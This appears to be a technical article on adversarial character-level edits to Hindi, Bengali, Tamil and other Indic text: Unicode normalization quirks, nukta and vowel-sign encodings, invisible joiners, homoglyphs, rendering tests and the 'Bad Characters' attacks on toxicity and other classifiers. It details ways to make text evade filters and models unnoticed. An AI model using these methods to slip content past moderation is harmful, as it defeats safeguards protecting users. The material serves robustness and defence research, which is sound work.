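Switching between accepted spellings such as हिन्दी and हिंदी becomes an attack when somebody searches through the variants. A message with ten such words has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, acceptable spellings, and an attacker could try them until one got past the filter. Converting every such word to the anusvara spelling is a milder test, which measures how consistent the model is. Calling both "attacks" would make an ordinary weakness look like a clever exploit, or hide how effective a search can be.

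हिनदी and पुत्सक are non-words, so "adversarial" fits them better, as long as readers can still recover the original words. They probably can with हिनदी, which sounds the same, but this is less certain with पुत्सक, which sounds different. चिन्ह is harder to classify because it breaks the official rule but is so common that it would often appear in the honest messages a filter processes.

Replacing बच्चा with बचा or कर्म with क्रम makes another real word, as replacing दिन with दीन does. A dictionary would therefore catch हिनदी and पुत्सक but not बचा or क्रम. A check of syllable structure would catch none of these four, because each still follows the Bureau's formula for a valid Hindi syllable.

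## The nukta dot and canonical equivalence

The nukta is a dot that turns one letter into another. It is easy to overlook on a phone screen, and Hindi writers often leave it out. Deleting it changes the text's appearance slightly. An attacker can also keep the dot and change only the encoding, because Unicode has two ways to encode most dotted letters.

### Dropping and adding the dot

Many Hindi speakers pronounce the loanword letters क़, ख़ and ग़ like the undotted letters, and newspapers and websites routinely drop the dots, so क़लम (*qalam*, "pen") is usually spelled कलम. More speakers pronounce ज़ and फ़ as *z* and *f*, but writers often drop those dots too, as in जरूर for ज़रूर (*zarūr*, "certainly").

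The dot under ड and ढ marks *ṛ* and *ṛh*, which a speaker makes by flapping the tongue against the roof of the mouth. These sounds are native to Hindi, and the standard spelling requires the dot. People sometimes forget it, as in पढना for पढ़ना (*paṛhnā*, "to read"), but a careful reader will see that as a mistake, unlike the spelling कलम.

| With the dot | Without it | What a Hindi reader makes of the second form |
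|---|---|---|
| सफ़ेद (*safed*, "white") | सफेद | the same word in a common spelling |
| तेज़ (*tez*, "fast") | तेज (*tej*, "radiance") | usually still "fast" |
| राज़ (*rāz*, "secret") | राज (*rāj*, "rule") | depends on the sentence |
| बड़ा (*baṛā*, "big") | बडा | a misspelling |
| पेड़ (*peṛ*, "tree") | पेड (*peḍ*) | a misspelling, or English "paid" |

In native Hindi words, plain ड appears mostly at the beginning of a word, after a nasal or in a doubled consonant, while ड़ appears between vowels and at the end of a word. The two letters therefore rarely distinguish one word from another, and a reader who sees बडा knows that बड़ा was intended. English loanwords break this pattern. For example, पेड ("paid") ends in plain ड after a vowel, as in पेड न्यूज़ ("paid news"), the Indian term for advertising that a newspaper prints as reporting.

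In Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, "horse" is घोडा and "vehicle" is गाडी, where Hindi has घोड़ा and गाड़ी. Dropping the dot from these Hindi words gives the normal Marathi spelling. If a classifier was trained on both languages, its training data probably contained both forms, although the undotted one may have appeared only in Marathi sentences.

Dropping a dot can mislead an abuse filter. Hindi has both ज़लील (*zalīl*, "contemptible") and जलील (*jalīl*, "glorious"), so deleting one dot turns an insult into praise. Readers are used to missing dots and will often still read the insult, so a classifier that takes the new word literally could misjudge what the writer meant.

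Adding a dot can also go unnoticed. Many Hindi speakers say *fir* for फिर (*phir*, "then") and *fūl* for फूल (*phūl*, "flower"), and some write फ़िर and फ़ूल to match their pronunciation. ड़ाल for डाल (*ḍāl*, "branch") is more conspicuous because no Hindi word begins with ड़. A dot under a letter that never takes one, such as म, is even more conspicuous. A program could reject it by checking against the Bureau of Indian Standards' list of seven letters that take a nukta, but the same check would reject correct Konkani spellings that use च with a nukta, which the Unicode Consortium describes.

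Bengali has three dotted letters, ড় (*ṛ*), ঢ় (*ṛh*) and য় (*y*), and their dots are mandatory. Without its dot, য় becomes য, which sounds like *j*. Deleting the dot turns হয় (*hoy*, "happens") into হয and বাড়ি (*bāṛi*, "house") into বাডি. Bengali readers would take both for misspellings but could probably still recover the words, because য and ড seldom stand alone in those positions.

The letter র (*ra*) looks like ব (*ba*) with a dot, but Unicode encodes it as its own code point, U+09B0, which contains no nukta. A program that deletes every Bengali nukta therefore leaves র unchanged. To remove the dot, an attacker has to replace the letter with ব, which turns রাত (*rāt*, "night") into বাত (*bāt*, "rheumatism").

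### One word, two strings

A reader sees three letters and signs in Hindi बड़ा ("big"): ब, ड़ and the long *ā*. As in the word for "tree", ड़ can be encoded as either U+095C or the pair U+0921 U+093C. UTF-8, the format most websites and files use for text, stores each Devanagari code point in three bytes.

| | With the single code point | With the letter and the nukta |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | बड़ा | बड़ा |
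| Code points | U+092C U+095C U+093E | U+092C U+0921 U+093C U+093E |
| Number of code points | 3 | 4 |
| UTF-8 bytes | E0 A4 AC, E0 A5 9C, E0 A4 BE | E0 A4 AC, E0 A4 A1, E0 A4 BC, E0 A4 BE |
| Number of bytes | 9 | 12 |

Ordinary string comparison treats these strings as unequal. In Python, `==` returns `False`, and `len` gives 3 for one and 4 for the other. A filter for a banned word stored with U+095C will miss the same word stored with a separate nukta.

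The difference also distorts the usual measures of edit size. Researchers often limit an attack by edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Going from U+095C to U+0921 U+093C takes one replacement and one insertion, so the distance is two. Removing the dot, to give बडा, takes only one edit, either replacing U+095C with U+0921 or deleting U+093C. The invisible change therefore counts as twice as large as the visible one.

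A program that deletes every U+093C from a Hindi text leaves the dot on each ड़ stored as the single code point U+095C. Two research teams could therefore apply "nukta deletion" to the same sentences and alter different numbers of words if their copies store the letter differently.

### What canonical equivalence means

These two strings are canonically equivalent. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), an annex to the Unicode Standard, defines canonical equivalence as a relation between characters or sequences that represent the same abstract character. When software displays them correctly, they should always look and behave the same. Mappings in the Unicode data files determine which pairs are equivalent, and one of these maps U+095C to U+0921 U+093C.

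Unicode also defines a looser relation, compatibility equivalence, between characters that have the same basic identity but may look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2. Devanagari letters have no compatibility mappings, so it does not affect बड़ा. It can matter in Tamil, which has no letter for *ph*. The Unicode Consortium notes that writers transcribing Sanskrit often put a superscript digit after the nearest Tamil letter, as in ப² for *pha*. Compatibility normalization turns this into ப2, which loses the distinction between a consonant mark and a number.

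Two normalization forms rely on canonical equivalence alone. NFD splits characters into their parts, and NFC then joins the parts again where the rules allow. Whistler states in a formula what both guarantee. If strings *x* and *y* are canonically equivalent, then

toNFC(*x*) = toNFC(*y*) and toNFD(*x*) = toNFD(*y*).

Normalizing a string again to the same form changes nothing, and converting it to NFD and then to NFC gives the same result as converting it directly to NFC. But the NFC and NFD versions of a string can differ, so two programs that both normalize may still produce different output if they use different forms.

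### Decomposing, sorting and recomposing

Normalization to NFC has three steps:

1. **Decompose.** The program replaces every character that has a canonical mapping with the sequence it maps to, and repeats this until nothing is left to replace. The Kannada vowel sign for long *o*, U+0CCB, needs two rounds. It first becomes U+0CCA U+0CD5, and then U+0CCA becomes U+0CC6 U+0CC2, so one code point ends up as three.
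2. **Sort the marks.** Unicode gives every character a number called its canonical combining class. Letters have class 0, and so do most Indic vowel signs. The nukta has class 7 and the virama class 9. Where marks with classes above 0 stand next to each other, the program puts them in ascending order. Characters of class 0 do not move, and no mark can move past them.
3. **Recompose.** The program goes through the string from the beginning, looking for pairs that have a single-character equivalent, and replaces them, unless the single character is on a list of exclusions.

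NFD stops after the marks are in order. The table follows both versions of बड़ा through all three steps.

| Step | Starting with U+095C | Starting with U+0921 U+093C |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+092C U+095C U+093E | U+092C U+0921 U+093C U+093E |
| After decomposing | U+092C U+0921 U+093C U+093E | U+092C U+0921 U+093C U+093E |
| After sorting | no change | no change |
| After recomposing | no change | no change |

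The strings become identical in the first step, decomposition. Sorting changes nothing because the nukta is the only mark with a combining class above 0. Recomposing also changes nothing because U+095C, the single code point for this pair, is on the composition exclusion list.

### Why NFC leaves ड़ in two parts

The exclusions cover all eight letters from U+0958 to U+095F: क़, ख़, ग़, ज़, ड़, ढ़, फ़ and य़. Hindi uses the first seven. NFC usually composes characters, but because of these exclusions it makes Hindi text with these code points longer.

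NFC does combine some other Devanagari letters with their nukta. It turns न and a nukta (U+0928 U+093C) into the single letter ऩ (U+0929), and likewise produces ऱ (U+0931) and ऴ (U+0934). Hindi rarely uses these letters, but Marathi can use ऱ with a virama for the eyelash form of *r*. A programmer who tested only ऩ would wrongly conclude that NFC joins every nukta to its letter.

Martin Dürst (2025) explained the choice on the Unicode mailing list after Neha Gupta asked why U+0958 was excluded. His *Normalization of Internationalized Identifiers* (1997) was the first proposal for what became NFC. He wrote that the purpose was to match the data people already had, not to save memory by using composed characters. Ideally, normalization would leave most names already in use unchanged. For Devanagari, the experts advised that this meant favouring the two-part forms, which the list of exclusions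 did.

In the same exchange, Charlotte Buff suggested that the experts' preference came from ISCII, the Indian standard that Unicode followed for its layout. ISCII writes क़ as two bytes, one for क and one for the nukta. The layout of the Devanagari block supports her suggestion. According to the Unicode Consortium, the positions from U+0955 to U+095F were empty or undefined in the 1988 edition of ISCII, so Unicode's eight excluded letters had no codes of their own in it. U+0929, U+0931 and U+0934 are in the part that Unicode took from ISCII, and NFC keeps them as single characters.

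This explanation fits Gurmukhi, the script of Punjabi, less well. The letters ਸ਼ (*sha*, U+0A36) and ਲ਼ (*ḷa*, U+0A33) are also in the part taken over from ISCII, and the 1991 edition does not treat them as a letter plus a nukta, yet NFC splits both. Treating dotted letters uniformly within the script may have mattered more than matching old data, but neither Dürst nor Buff discusses the Gurmukhi letters.

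Whatever the reasons, the decision is permanent, because Unicode promises that text normalized under one version will stay normalized under all later ones. If NFC started to produce U+095C, every normalized Hindi text containing ड़ would no longer be normalized. Whistler describes these script-specific exclusions as a one-time adjustment. They date from 2001 and have not changed since.

The Unicode Consortium's guidance can still mislead developers. In a table in its chapter on South Asian scripts, the Consortium warns against building consonants out of half-forms and vertical strokes. The table's "Use" column lists U+095B for ज़, U+0959 for ख़ and U+095A for ग़. The table addresses a different mistake, but a developer who used these code points would produce text that every form of normalization changes.

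### Bengali, Gurmukhi and Odia letters

The same exclusions apply in three related scripts.

| Script | Letters with two encodings | Single code points | Two-part form | NFC gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | क़ ख़ ग़ ज़ ड़ ढ़ फ़ य़ | U+0958 to U+095F | letter and U+093C | two parts |
| Devanagari | ऩ ऱ ऴ | U+0929, U+0931, U+0934 | letter and U+093C | single code point |
| Bengali | ড় ঢ় য় | U+09DC, U+09DD, U+09DF | letter and U+09BC | two parts |
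| Gurmukhi | ਲ਼ ਸ਼ ਖ਼ ਗ਼ ਜ਼ ਫ਼ | U+0A33, U+0A36, U+0A59 to U+0A5B, U+0A5E | letter and U+0A3C | two parts |
| Odia | ଡ଼ ଢ଼ | U+0B5C, U+0B5D | letter and U+0B3C | two parts |

The Unicode Consortium's data file *NamedSequencesProv-13.0.0.txt* lists names for many of these two-part forms, such as "Bengali sequence for letter RRA" for U+09A1 U+09BC. The Gurmukhi letter ੜ (*ṛa*, U+0A5C) is an exception. ISCII encoded it as ਡ with a nukta, but in Unicode it is a separate letter with no decomposition. Gujarati and Telugu have a nukta but no single code points for dotted letters, so an attacker cannot switch between encodings in those scripts.

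How much this matters depends on how often the letters occur. Most of Hindi's dotted letters occur in loanwords, and many writers omit the dot. In Bengali, য় and ড় occur in some of the most common words, including হয় ("happens") and বড় ("big"). The Odia language's name, ଓଡ଼ିଆ (*oṛiā*), contains ଡ଼. An attacker could change the encoding of several words in an ordinary sentence in these languages without changing how it looks.

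The variants multiply as they do with the anusvara spellings, because an attacker can switch each dotted letter between its two encodings independently. हाफ़िज़ (*hāfiz*, one who knows the Quran by heart) has two such letters, so it has four encodings. Unlike the anusvara spellings, these variants all look the same, so readers won't notice the change.

Bengali also shows why a filter cannot always prefer either a single code point or a sequence. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, publishes rules on which characters a name may contain. Its *Reference LGR for script* (2020) allows the Bengali nukta only in three two-part sequences, presumably those for ড়, ঢ় and য়. This is in line with NFC and keeps the dot from appearing under any other letter. The rules suit short names better than running text, where a filter must handle whatever people type.

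### Vowel signs with two encodings

In Tamil, Bengali and Odia, each vowel sign that surrounds a consonant, such as the Tamil sign for short *o*, has two encodings.

| Script | Vowel sign | Single code point | Equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | *o* | U+09CB | U+09C7 U+09BE |
| Bengali | *au* | U+09CC | U+09C7 U+09D7 |
| Odia | *o* | U+0B4B | U+0B47 U+0B3E |
| Odia | *au* | U+0B4C | U+0B47 U+0B57 |
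| Tamil | short *o* | U+0BCA | U+0BC6 U+0BBE |
| Tamil | long *o* | U+0BCB | U+0BC7 U+0BBE |
| Tamil | *au* | U+0BCC | U+0BC6 U+0BD7 |

None of these signs is on the exclusion list, so NFC produces the single code point. For Tamil, the Unicode Consortium calls this the preferred form and the one in common use. Malayalam has three similar signs, and Kannada has several more. Tamil has no nukta letters, so vowel signs are the main opportunity for this kind of edit.

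The Bengali word ঘোড়া (*ghoṛā*, "horse") contains both a two-part vowel sign and a dotted letter, which NFC treats in opposite ways.

| Version | Stored as | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| single code points throughout | U+0998 U+09CB U+09DC U+09BE | 4 |
| NFC | U+0998 U+09CB U+09A1 U+09BC U+09BE | 5 |
| NFD | U+0998 U+09C7 U+09BE U+09A1 U+09BC U+09BE | 6 |

The shortest version is in neither NFC nor NFD. If a developer converts the training data to NFC but the messages to NFD, the vowel sign will still differ between them.

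### When the nukta and the virama change places

In लफ़्ज़ (*lafz*, "word"), the letter फ़ has both a nukta and a virama, which joins it to the ज़. If someone stores the virama before the nukta, the sorting step in normalization puts the nukta first, because its combining class is 7 and the virama's is 9.

The फ़ and its virama therefore have three equivalent encodings:

- U+095E U+094D, with the single code point for फ़
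- U+092B U+093C U+094D, with the nukta before the virama
- U+092B U+094D U+093C, with the virama before the nukta

NFC and NFD both turn all three sequences into U+092B U+093C U+094D. Since ज़ has two encodings, the whole word has six. The version with the virama before the nukta is riskier for an attacker who wants the edit to stay invisible. Canonically equivalent sequences should look the same, but a shaping engine that checks the order of marks before sorting them may draw a dotted circle.

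Devanagari vowel signs, however, have class 0, so normalization does not move a nukta across them. If someone stores बड़ा with the nukta at the end, as U+092C U+0921 U+093E U+093C, the dot stays after the vowel sign and the string remains different from the correct one. The Unicode Consortium describes a similar case in Gurmukhi. Older Sikh texts sometimes put two vowel signs on one consonant, and the two possible orders of U+0A4B and U+0A41 are not equivalent because both signs have class 0. The Consortium tells writers to put U+0A4B first, but normalization does not enforce this order.

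### Which edits normalization removes

| Edit | Example | Does NFC undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| one code point for ड़ replaced with two, or the reverse | U+095C, U+0921 U+093C | yes |
| two-part vowel sign replaced with its halves | U+09CB, U+09C7 U+09BE | yes |
| virama stored before the nukta | U+092B U+094D U+093C | yes |
| nukta stored after a vowel sign | U+0921 U+093E U+093C | no |
| dot deleted | बड़ा, बडा | no |
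| dot added | फिर, फ़िर | no |

According to Wiktionary's *Unicode normalization*, Wikipedia and its sister sites convert text to NFC whenever somebody saves a page. Edits that NFC undoes, all of which are changes of encoding, therefore do not survive there. If an attacker put U+095C into a Hindi article, the saved page would contain U+0921 U+093C instead.

This could make the single code points more disruptive for some models. U+095C and U+09DF would be rare in the training data of a model that learned Hindi or Bengali mostly from such pages, so the model might treat words containing them as unfamiliar. The single code points do appear in other web text and some typing software, so how unfamiliar they are depends on the training data.

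Unicode does not require programs to normalize their input. Whistler notes that some processes need not respect canonical equivalence, and that equivalent strings with different encodings will not match in a plain binary comparison. A language model splits a message by looking up stored sequences in a fixed vocabulary, so two encodings of बड़ा can reach the model as different words. Some models' tokenizers normalize text before this lookup and others don't. In the abstract of his 1997 proposal, Dürst wrote that multiple encodings caused trouble only in identifiers, which computers compare by their binary form, and this was reasonable when people were the ones reading running text.

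Whistler warns that joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string. Suppose a chat service normalizes a Bengali message in pieces, and one piece ends with U+09C7 while the next begins with U+09BE. Normalization leaves each piece unchanged, but together the two characters form the two-part encoding of *o*, so the service has to normalize the joined message again to get U+09CB.

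## Identical-looking text that normalization leaves different

NFC merges only the sequences that Unicode's data files declare equivalent, so many others that look alike stay different. An attacker can use these to make edits that the usual cleaning step doesn't remove. The edits stay hidden if the reader's software draws the altered text normally, but some programs draw a dotted circle, which reveals them.

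### Letters built from parts

A writer can assemble आ (*ā*) from अ and the vowel sign ा, and other vowel letters can be assembled from parts too. The Unicode Consortium lists 17 such letters in Devanagari and puts the assembled versions under "Do Not Use". The table shows five of them and one from each of three other scripts.

| Letter | Single code point | "Do Not Use" |
|---|---|---|
| आ (*ā*) | U+0906 | U+0905 U+093E |
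| ई (*ī*) | U+0908 | U+0930 U+094D U+0907 |
| ऊ (*ū*) | U+090A | U+0909 U+0941 |
| ऐ (*ai*) | U+0910 | U+090F U+0947 |
| ओ (*o*) | U+0913 | U+0905 U+094B, or U+0906 U+0947 |
| Bengali আ (*ā*) | U+0986 | U+0985 U+09BE |
| Kannada ಊ (*ū*) | U+0C8A | U+0C89 U+0CBE |
| Malayalam ഈ (*ī*) | U+0D08 | U+0D07 U+0D57 |

The sequence for ई is the least obvious. It works because इ with the hook form of र above it looks like ई.

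Unicode cannot declare the pairs equivalent now, because it guarantees that normalized text stays normalized. A program cannot simply forbid vowel signs after vowel letters either, because in Kokborok, a language of Tripura in northeast India that uses the Bengali script, উ followed by া is the correct spelling of one vowel.

The sign ा can also supply the stem that a half-form lacks, so घ, a virama and ा can together look like a plain घ. An attacker could store घर (*ghar*, "house") as the four code points U+0918 U+094D U+093E U+0930 instead of the usual two. The Consortium's table lists these sequences for 33 consonants, each with a second version that adds a zero-width joiner after the virama. The Consortium also warns against such sequences for conjuncts such as क्ष and त्त.

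### Marks repeated, misplaced or replaced

When a vowel sign is typed twice, the second copy may be drawn exactly over the first. This happens with the े in से (*se*, "from") unless the font stacks the two signs, whereas a second ा adds another visible stroke.

A misplaced nukta can be equally hard to see. ज़िंदगी (*zindagī*, "life") begins with ज, a nukta and the sign for short *i*. If an attacker stores the nukta after the vowel sign, NFC leaves it there. The dot probably still appears under ज, because the rendering engine draws that vowel sign to the left of the letter. With a sign drawn on the right, such as ा, the dot could appear under the wrong stroke.

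Replacing one mark with another can also produce identical-looking text. The Devanagari grave accent (U+0953) is easily confused with the vowel sign े (U+0947), and normalization does not convert either one to the other. Unicode originally included the accent for writing Sanskrit in Latin letters and now discourages its use.

### When software draws a dotted circle

Lindenberg (2020), in *Issues in Devanagari cluster validation*, tested how browsers and fonts handle sequences like these by displaying each one in Edge, Firefox and Safari and recording whether a dotted circle appeared. The table gives some of his results for the browsers' ordinary Devanagari engines with the font Noto Sans Devanagari.

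| Sequence | Stored as | Edge (old version) | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| आ from parts | U+0905 U+093E | circle | circle | circle |
| ऊ from parts | U+0909 U+0941 | no circle | circle | circle |
| ई from parts | U+0930 U+094D U+0907 | no circle | circle | no circle |
| ख from half-form and stem | U+0916 U+094D U+093E | circle | circle | circle |
| क with two *u* signs | U+0915 U+0941 U+0941 | circle | no circle | circle |
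| क with two anusvaras | U+0915 U+0902 U+0902 | circle | no circle | circle |
| क with two nuktas | U+0915 U+093C U+093C | no circle | no circle | circle |
| nukta after the *i* sign | U+0915 U+093F U+093C | no circle | no circle | no circle |
| grave accent on क | U+0915 U+0953 | no circle | no circle | no circle |

The textbook example, आ built from अ and ा, is a poor choice for an attacker because all three browsers exposed it. None of them exposed the misplaced nukta or the grave accent. Lindenberg suggests that a writer might put the nukta after a vowel sign either to change the vowel's sound or because they don't know it belongs before the sign. He thinks only the first reason would justify supporting that order.

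Text without a circle can still look different from the usual spelling. Safari put no circle into the three-part ई, but it didn't turn the र into a hook when Lindenberg placed र and a virama before two other vowel letters. It may therefore have drawn the three-part ई as a separate र next to इ, which no reader would take for ई. A doubled mark without a circle could also appear as two stacked marks, and Lindenberg recommends that fonts stack them so that readers can see the repetition.

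Changing the font could change the result within one browser. A font can make Firefox or Safari use a different engine, the Universal Shaping Engine, and both browsers drew a dotted circle at the misplaced nukta when tested with a font modified to do this. Annapurna, a font that does its own syllable checking, inserted circles only for repeated marks, so it showed none for आ built from parts. Devanagari MT does no checking and has no dotted circle.

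The engines differ partly because their specifications differ. Microsoft's documented pattern for Devanagari syllables allows a vowel sign after a vowel letter, which the Unicode Standard forbids. Lindenberg reads the Standard as having no single definition of a valid syllable, only statements scattered across a chapter.

Lindenberg's result for Edge is out of date because Microsoft has since replaced that version with one that uses HarfBuzz, the text-shaping engine in Firefox. Unless HarfBuzz's rules have changed, Edge should now display these sequences as Firefox did in 2020. It would then reveal when ऊ and ई are built from parts, but would no longer draw circles for doubled *u* signs and doubled anusvaras.

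### What people type

Honest writers produce some of these sequences as well. Miśra (2024), in *Text Rendering, Input, Search and Processing in Indian Languages*, describes them from the point of view of Apple's internationalization work. The document is dated September 2024 and carries a 2026 number in Unicode's document register. According to Miśra, many users think of आ as अ plus a vowel sign and type it that way. He also lists:

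- repeated marks, as in के (*ke*, "of") with two *e* signs or में (*mẽ*, "in") with two anusvaras
- marks in the wrong order, such as the anusvara before the *u* sign in कुटुंब (*kuṭumb*, "family")
- the sign for short *i* typed before its consonant, where it appears on the page, instead of after it
- similar characters, such as नॆ with the short *e* sign U+0946 for ने, or ङ (*ṅa*) for ड़ (*ṛa*)

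He gives no counts, so it is unclear how often any of these occur, but they make a malformed word weak evidence of an attack.

He thinks different sequences should not look identical on screen, because people could use them for phishing. He wants software to draw a dotted circle when आ is built from parts and wherever a repeated mark cannot stack, and he wants a standard to fix which sequences get one. A doubled े would get a circle, but a doubled ा would not, since the reader can see the second stroke. A blanket ban on repeated signs would spoil spellings such as क्यााा, a drawn-out *kyā* ("what"), which appear in novels, magazines and social media posts.

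Miśra would also leave अी and अे alone. A minority of Hindi writers use them for ई and ए, and they don't look like any other sequence. The same goes for a nukta under a vowel letter, as in अ़ली (*alī*, the name Ali), which is common when writers transcribe Arabic and Persian words. A filter that accepted only sequences fitting the Bureau of Indian Standards' formula for Hindi would reject all of these.

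To prevent these mistakes, he proposes a keyboard in which a key's output depends on the character before it. The *e* key would produce the letter ए at the start of a word and the sign े after a consonant. Pressing it again after से would give सेए instead of adding a second sign to the same letter. This should reduce accidental errors in ordinary text, but an attacker can bypass the keyboard by generating sequences with a program. For search, he suggests matching regular variants such as हिंदी and हिन्दी, and shows iOS 18 finding इन्द्र in a search for इंद्र.

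Rules about valid sequences cannot catch some pairs, because both members are valid. Miśra's example is टँग. In Hindi it is ट, a candrabindu and ग (U+091F U+0901 U+0917). In Marathi it is ट, the vowel sign ॅ, an anusvara and ग (U+091F U+0945 U+0902 U+0917). The two look identical but differ in sound and meaning. Detecting that one of them is out of place requires knowing the language of the text.

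### Joiners with nothing to do

Between two plain letters, as in कमल (*kamal*, "lotus"), zero-width joiners and non-joiners normally do not change how the text looks. Each of the word's two gaps between letters can hold a joiner, a non-joiner or neither, which gives 3² = 9 encodings that look the same. An attacker can also put several joiners in one gap, so the number of encodings has no upper limit.

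In Bengali, some combinations of consonant and vowel sign, such as গু (*gu*), have a traditional fused shape and a plainer modern one. Unicode lets writers request the fused shape with a joiner and the plain one with a non-joiner. If the reader's font already uses the plain shape, adding the non-joiner changes the stored text from U+0997 U+09C1 to U+0997 U+200C U+09C1 without changing how it looks.

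A joiner can also come before the virama. Unicode defines the non-joiner in that position only for Malayalam, where it requests the modern form of a conjunct. In Lindenberg's tests, all three browsers accepted this placement in Devanagari without showing a dotted circle, again with their ordinary engines.

### Letters with an older encoding

Some duplicates exist because the standard changed. The Malayalam chillus, Bengali khanda ta and the Marathi eyelash *r* each have an older encoding that ends in a virama and a zero-width joiner.

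| Letter | Current encoding | Older encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Malayalam ൺ (*ṇ*) | U+0D7A | U+0D23 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Malayalam ൻ (*n*) | U+0D7B | U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Malayalam ർ (*r*) | U+0D7C | U+0D30 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Malayalam ൽ (*l*) | U+0D7D | U+0D32 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Malayalam ൾ (*ḷ*) | U+0D7E | U+0D33 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Bengali ৎ (*t*) | U+09CE | U+09A4 U+09CD U+200D |
| Marathi eyelash *r* | U+0931 U+094D | U+0930 U+094D U+200D |

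Bengali khanda ta got its own code point in Unicode 4.1, in 2005, and the Malayalam chillus got theirs in 2008. Before that, these letters were encoded as longer sequences, and NFC does not convert between the old and new encodings. In fonts that support both, the Malayalam word അവൻ (*avan*, "he") looks the same with three code points as with five, and the Bengali word হঠাৎ (*haṭhāt*, "suddenly") looks the same with four as with six. An attacker could pass off the older encoding as ordinary old text.

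The Malayalam conjunct in എന്റെ (*enṯe*, "my") has three encodings:

- U+0D7B U+0D4D U+0D31, the one Unicode has recommended since version 5.1
- U+0D28 U+0D4D U+0D31, with the ordinary letter *n*
- U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D U+0D31, with a joiner

According to the Unicode Consortium, all three encodings are widespread because software makers were slow to adopt the recommended one. The Consortium tells them to treat the second as equivalent to the first. The third is ambiguous because its first three code points are also the old encoding of the chillu ൻ. When റ follows them, the sequence can represent ൻ and റ as separate letters, as in the Malayalam spelling of "enroll", where the sound is different. Converting every instance of the third encoding to the first would misspell such words, so a program has to determine which convention the writer followed.

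### Lookalikes from other scripts

Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points even when they look the same. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models process source code, uses two lists that Unicode publishes to address these lookalikes.

 

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* describes two lists, one of characters that fonts are meant to draw with the same shape and one of characters that people often confuse although fonts should draw them differently.

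The Gurmukhi letter ਠ (U+0A20) closely resembles Devanagari ठ (U+0920), and replacing the last letter of पाठ (*pāṭh*, "lesson") gives पाਠ. The swap works less well in ठीक (*ṭhīk*, "fine"), where a Devanagari vowel sign would follow the Gurmukhi letter. Text-shaping engines usually handle each script separately, so the sign would have no Devanagari letter to attach to and would probably appear with a dotted circle. Latin and Cyrillic lookalikes rarely cause this problem because those letters seldom carry separate marks.

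Several Telugu and Kannada letters look alike, such as Telugu అ and Kannada ಅ, both *a*. The visarga in दुःख (*duḥkh*, "sorrow") looks much like a colon, so दु:ख can pass for the same word, although software will treat the colon as punctuation inside the word.

In Tamil, the right half of the vowel sign ௌ (*au*) has the same shape as the letter ள (*ḷa*), so மௌனம் (*mauṉam*, "silence") and மெளனம் are nearly indistinguishable. NFC joins the two halves of the vowel sign if the right half is encoded as U+0BD7, but leaves them separate if it is the letter ள (U+0BB3).

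### The "Bad Characters" experiments

The best-known experiments on invisible edits did not study Indic spelling. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of edit:

- invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and joiners
- homoglyphs, which are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape
- reorderings, which use control characters for right-to-left text so that the screen shows a different order from the stored one
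- deletions, which add a character and then a backspace that removes it from view

They treated each model as a black box and searched for the most damaging edits with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which reuses the method against fact-checking systems, gives the goal as a formula:

*x*′ = argmin *o*ᵧ(*x*), with at most ε changes to the original text.

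Here *o*ᵧ(*x*) is the model's score for the correct answer *y*, so the search is for the altered text that lowers this score most. In those experiments, the chosen edits were often to names and main verbs, the words a factual claim depends on.

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models on five tasks: translation, toxic-content detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. One edit could significantly reduce performance, and three could break most models. When any wrong answer counted as success, the attacks reduced performance to nearly zero. Systems from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face were all vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of edit.

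In one example, adding hidden characters and backspaces to "You are a coward and a fool" lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. Before the problem was reported to Google, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible joiners returned none.

Such edits are of little use if a messaging service strips them out. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for SMS and its successor, RCS, and found that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS phones. The paper describes the test as a sanity check for its spam attacks, so it doesn't show how each Indic joiner or mark would fare.

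The numbers from *Bad Characters* may not carry over to Indic text. *Fact-Saboteurs* attributes the attack's success mainly to the added characters being missing from the model's vocabulary. Joiners, however, are part of normal spelling in Marathi, Bengali and older Malayalam text, so a model trained on those languages may have seen many of them. A misplaced nukta or a vowel letter built from parts also uses common characters, but in an unusual order or combination.

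Boucher and colleagues mostly set aside bugs in display software and defined an invisible edit as one that a standards-compliant program draws without a noticeable change. But for Devanagari, the specifications conflict on what a compliant program should draw. As an alternative, Boucher and colleagues mention comparing images of the original and altered text pixel by pixel, which suits Indic scripts better if researchers repeat it across the fonts and browsers their readers use.

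## What tokenizers make of altered Indic text

An edit can change a model's answer only if it changes the numbers that the model receives. Software produces those numbers in three steps:

1. Some systems normalize the text first.
2. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word (a subword), a character or a single byte.
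3. The model looks up a vector, a list of learned numbers, for each token.

Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when that token appears in the training text, so rare tokens tend to have poorly trained vectors. A small edit can therefore do a lot of damage if it replaces a common word's token with several rare ones.

### One changed mark in a Hindi word

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build their vocabulary. The method starts with single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. Common words end up as one token, and rare words remain split into several.

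*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) uses the Hindi word विद्यालय (*vidyālay*, "school") as an example. Shravan's tokenizer, adapted from one of OpenAI's, has a single token for the whole word, number 67,123. The table compares the word with a misspelling that has a long *i* instead of the short one.

| | विद्यालय | वीद्यालय |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | 8 | 8 |
| Bytes | 24 | 24 |
| First vowel sign | U+093F, bytes E0 A4 BF | U+0940, bytes E0 A5 80 |
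| Tokens | 1 | at least 2, unless the misspelling has its own token |

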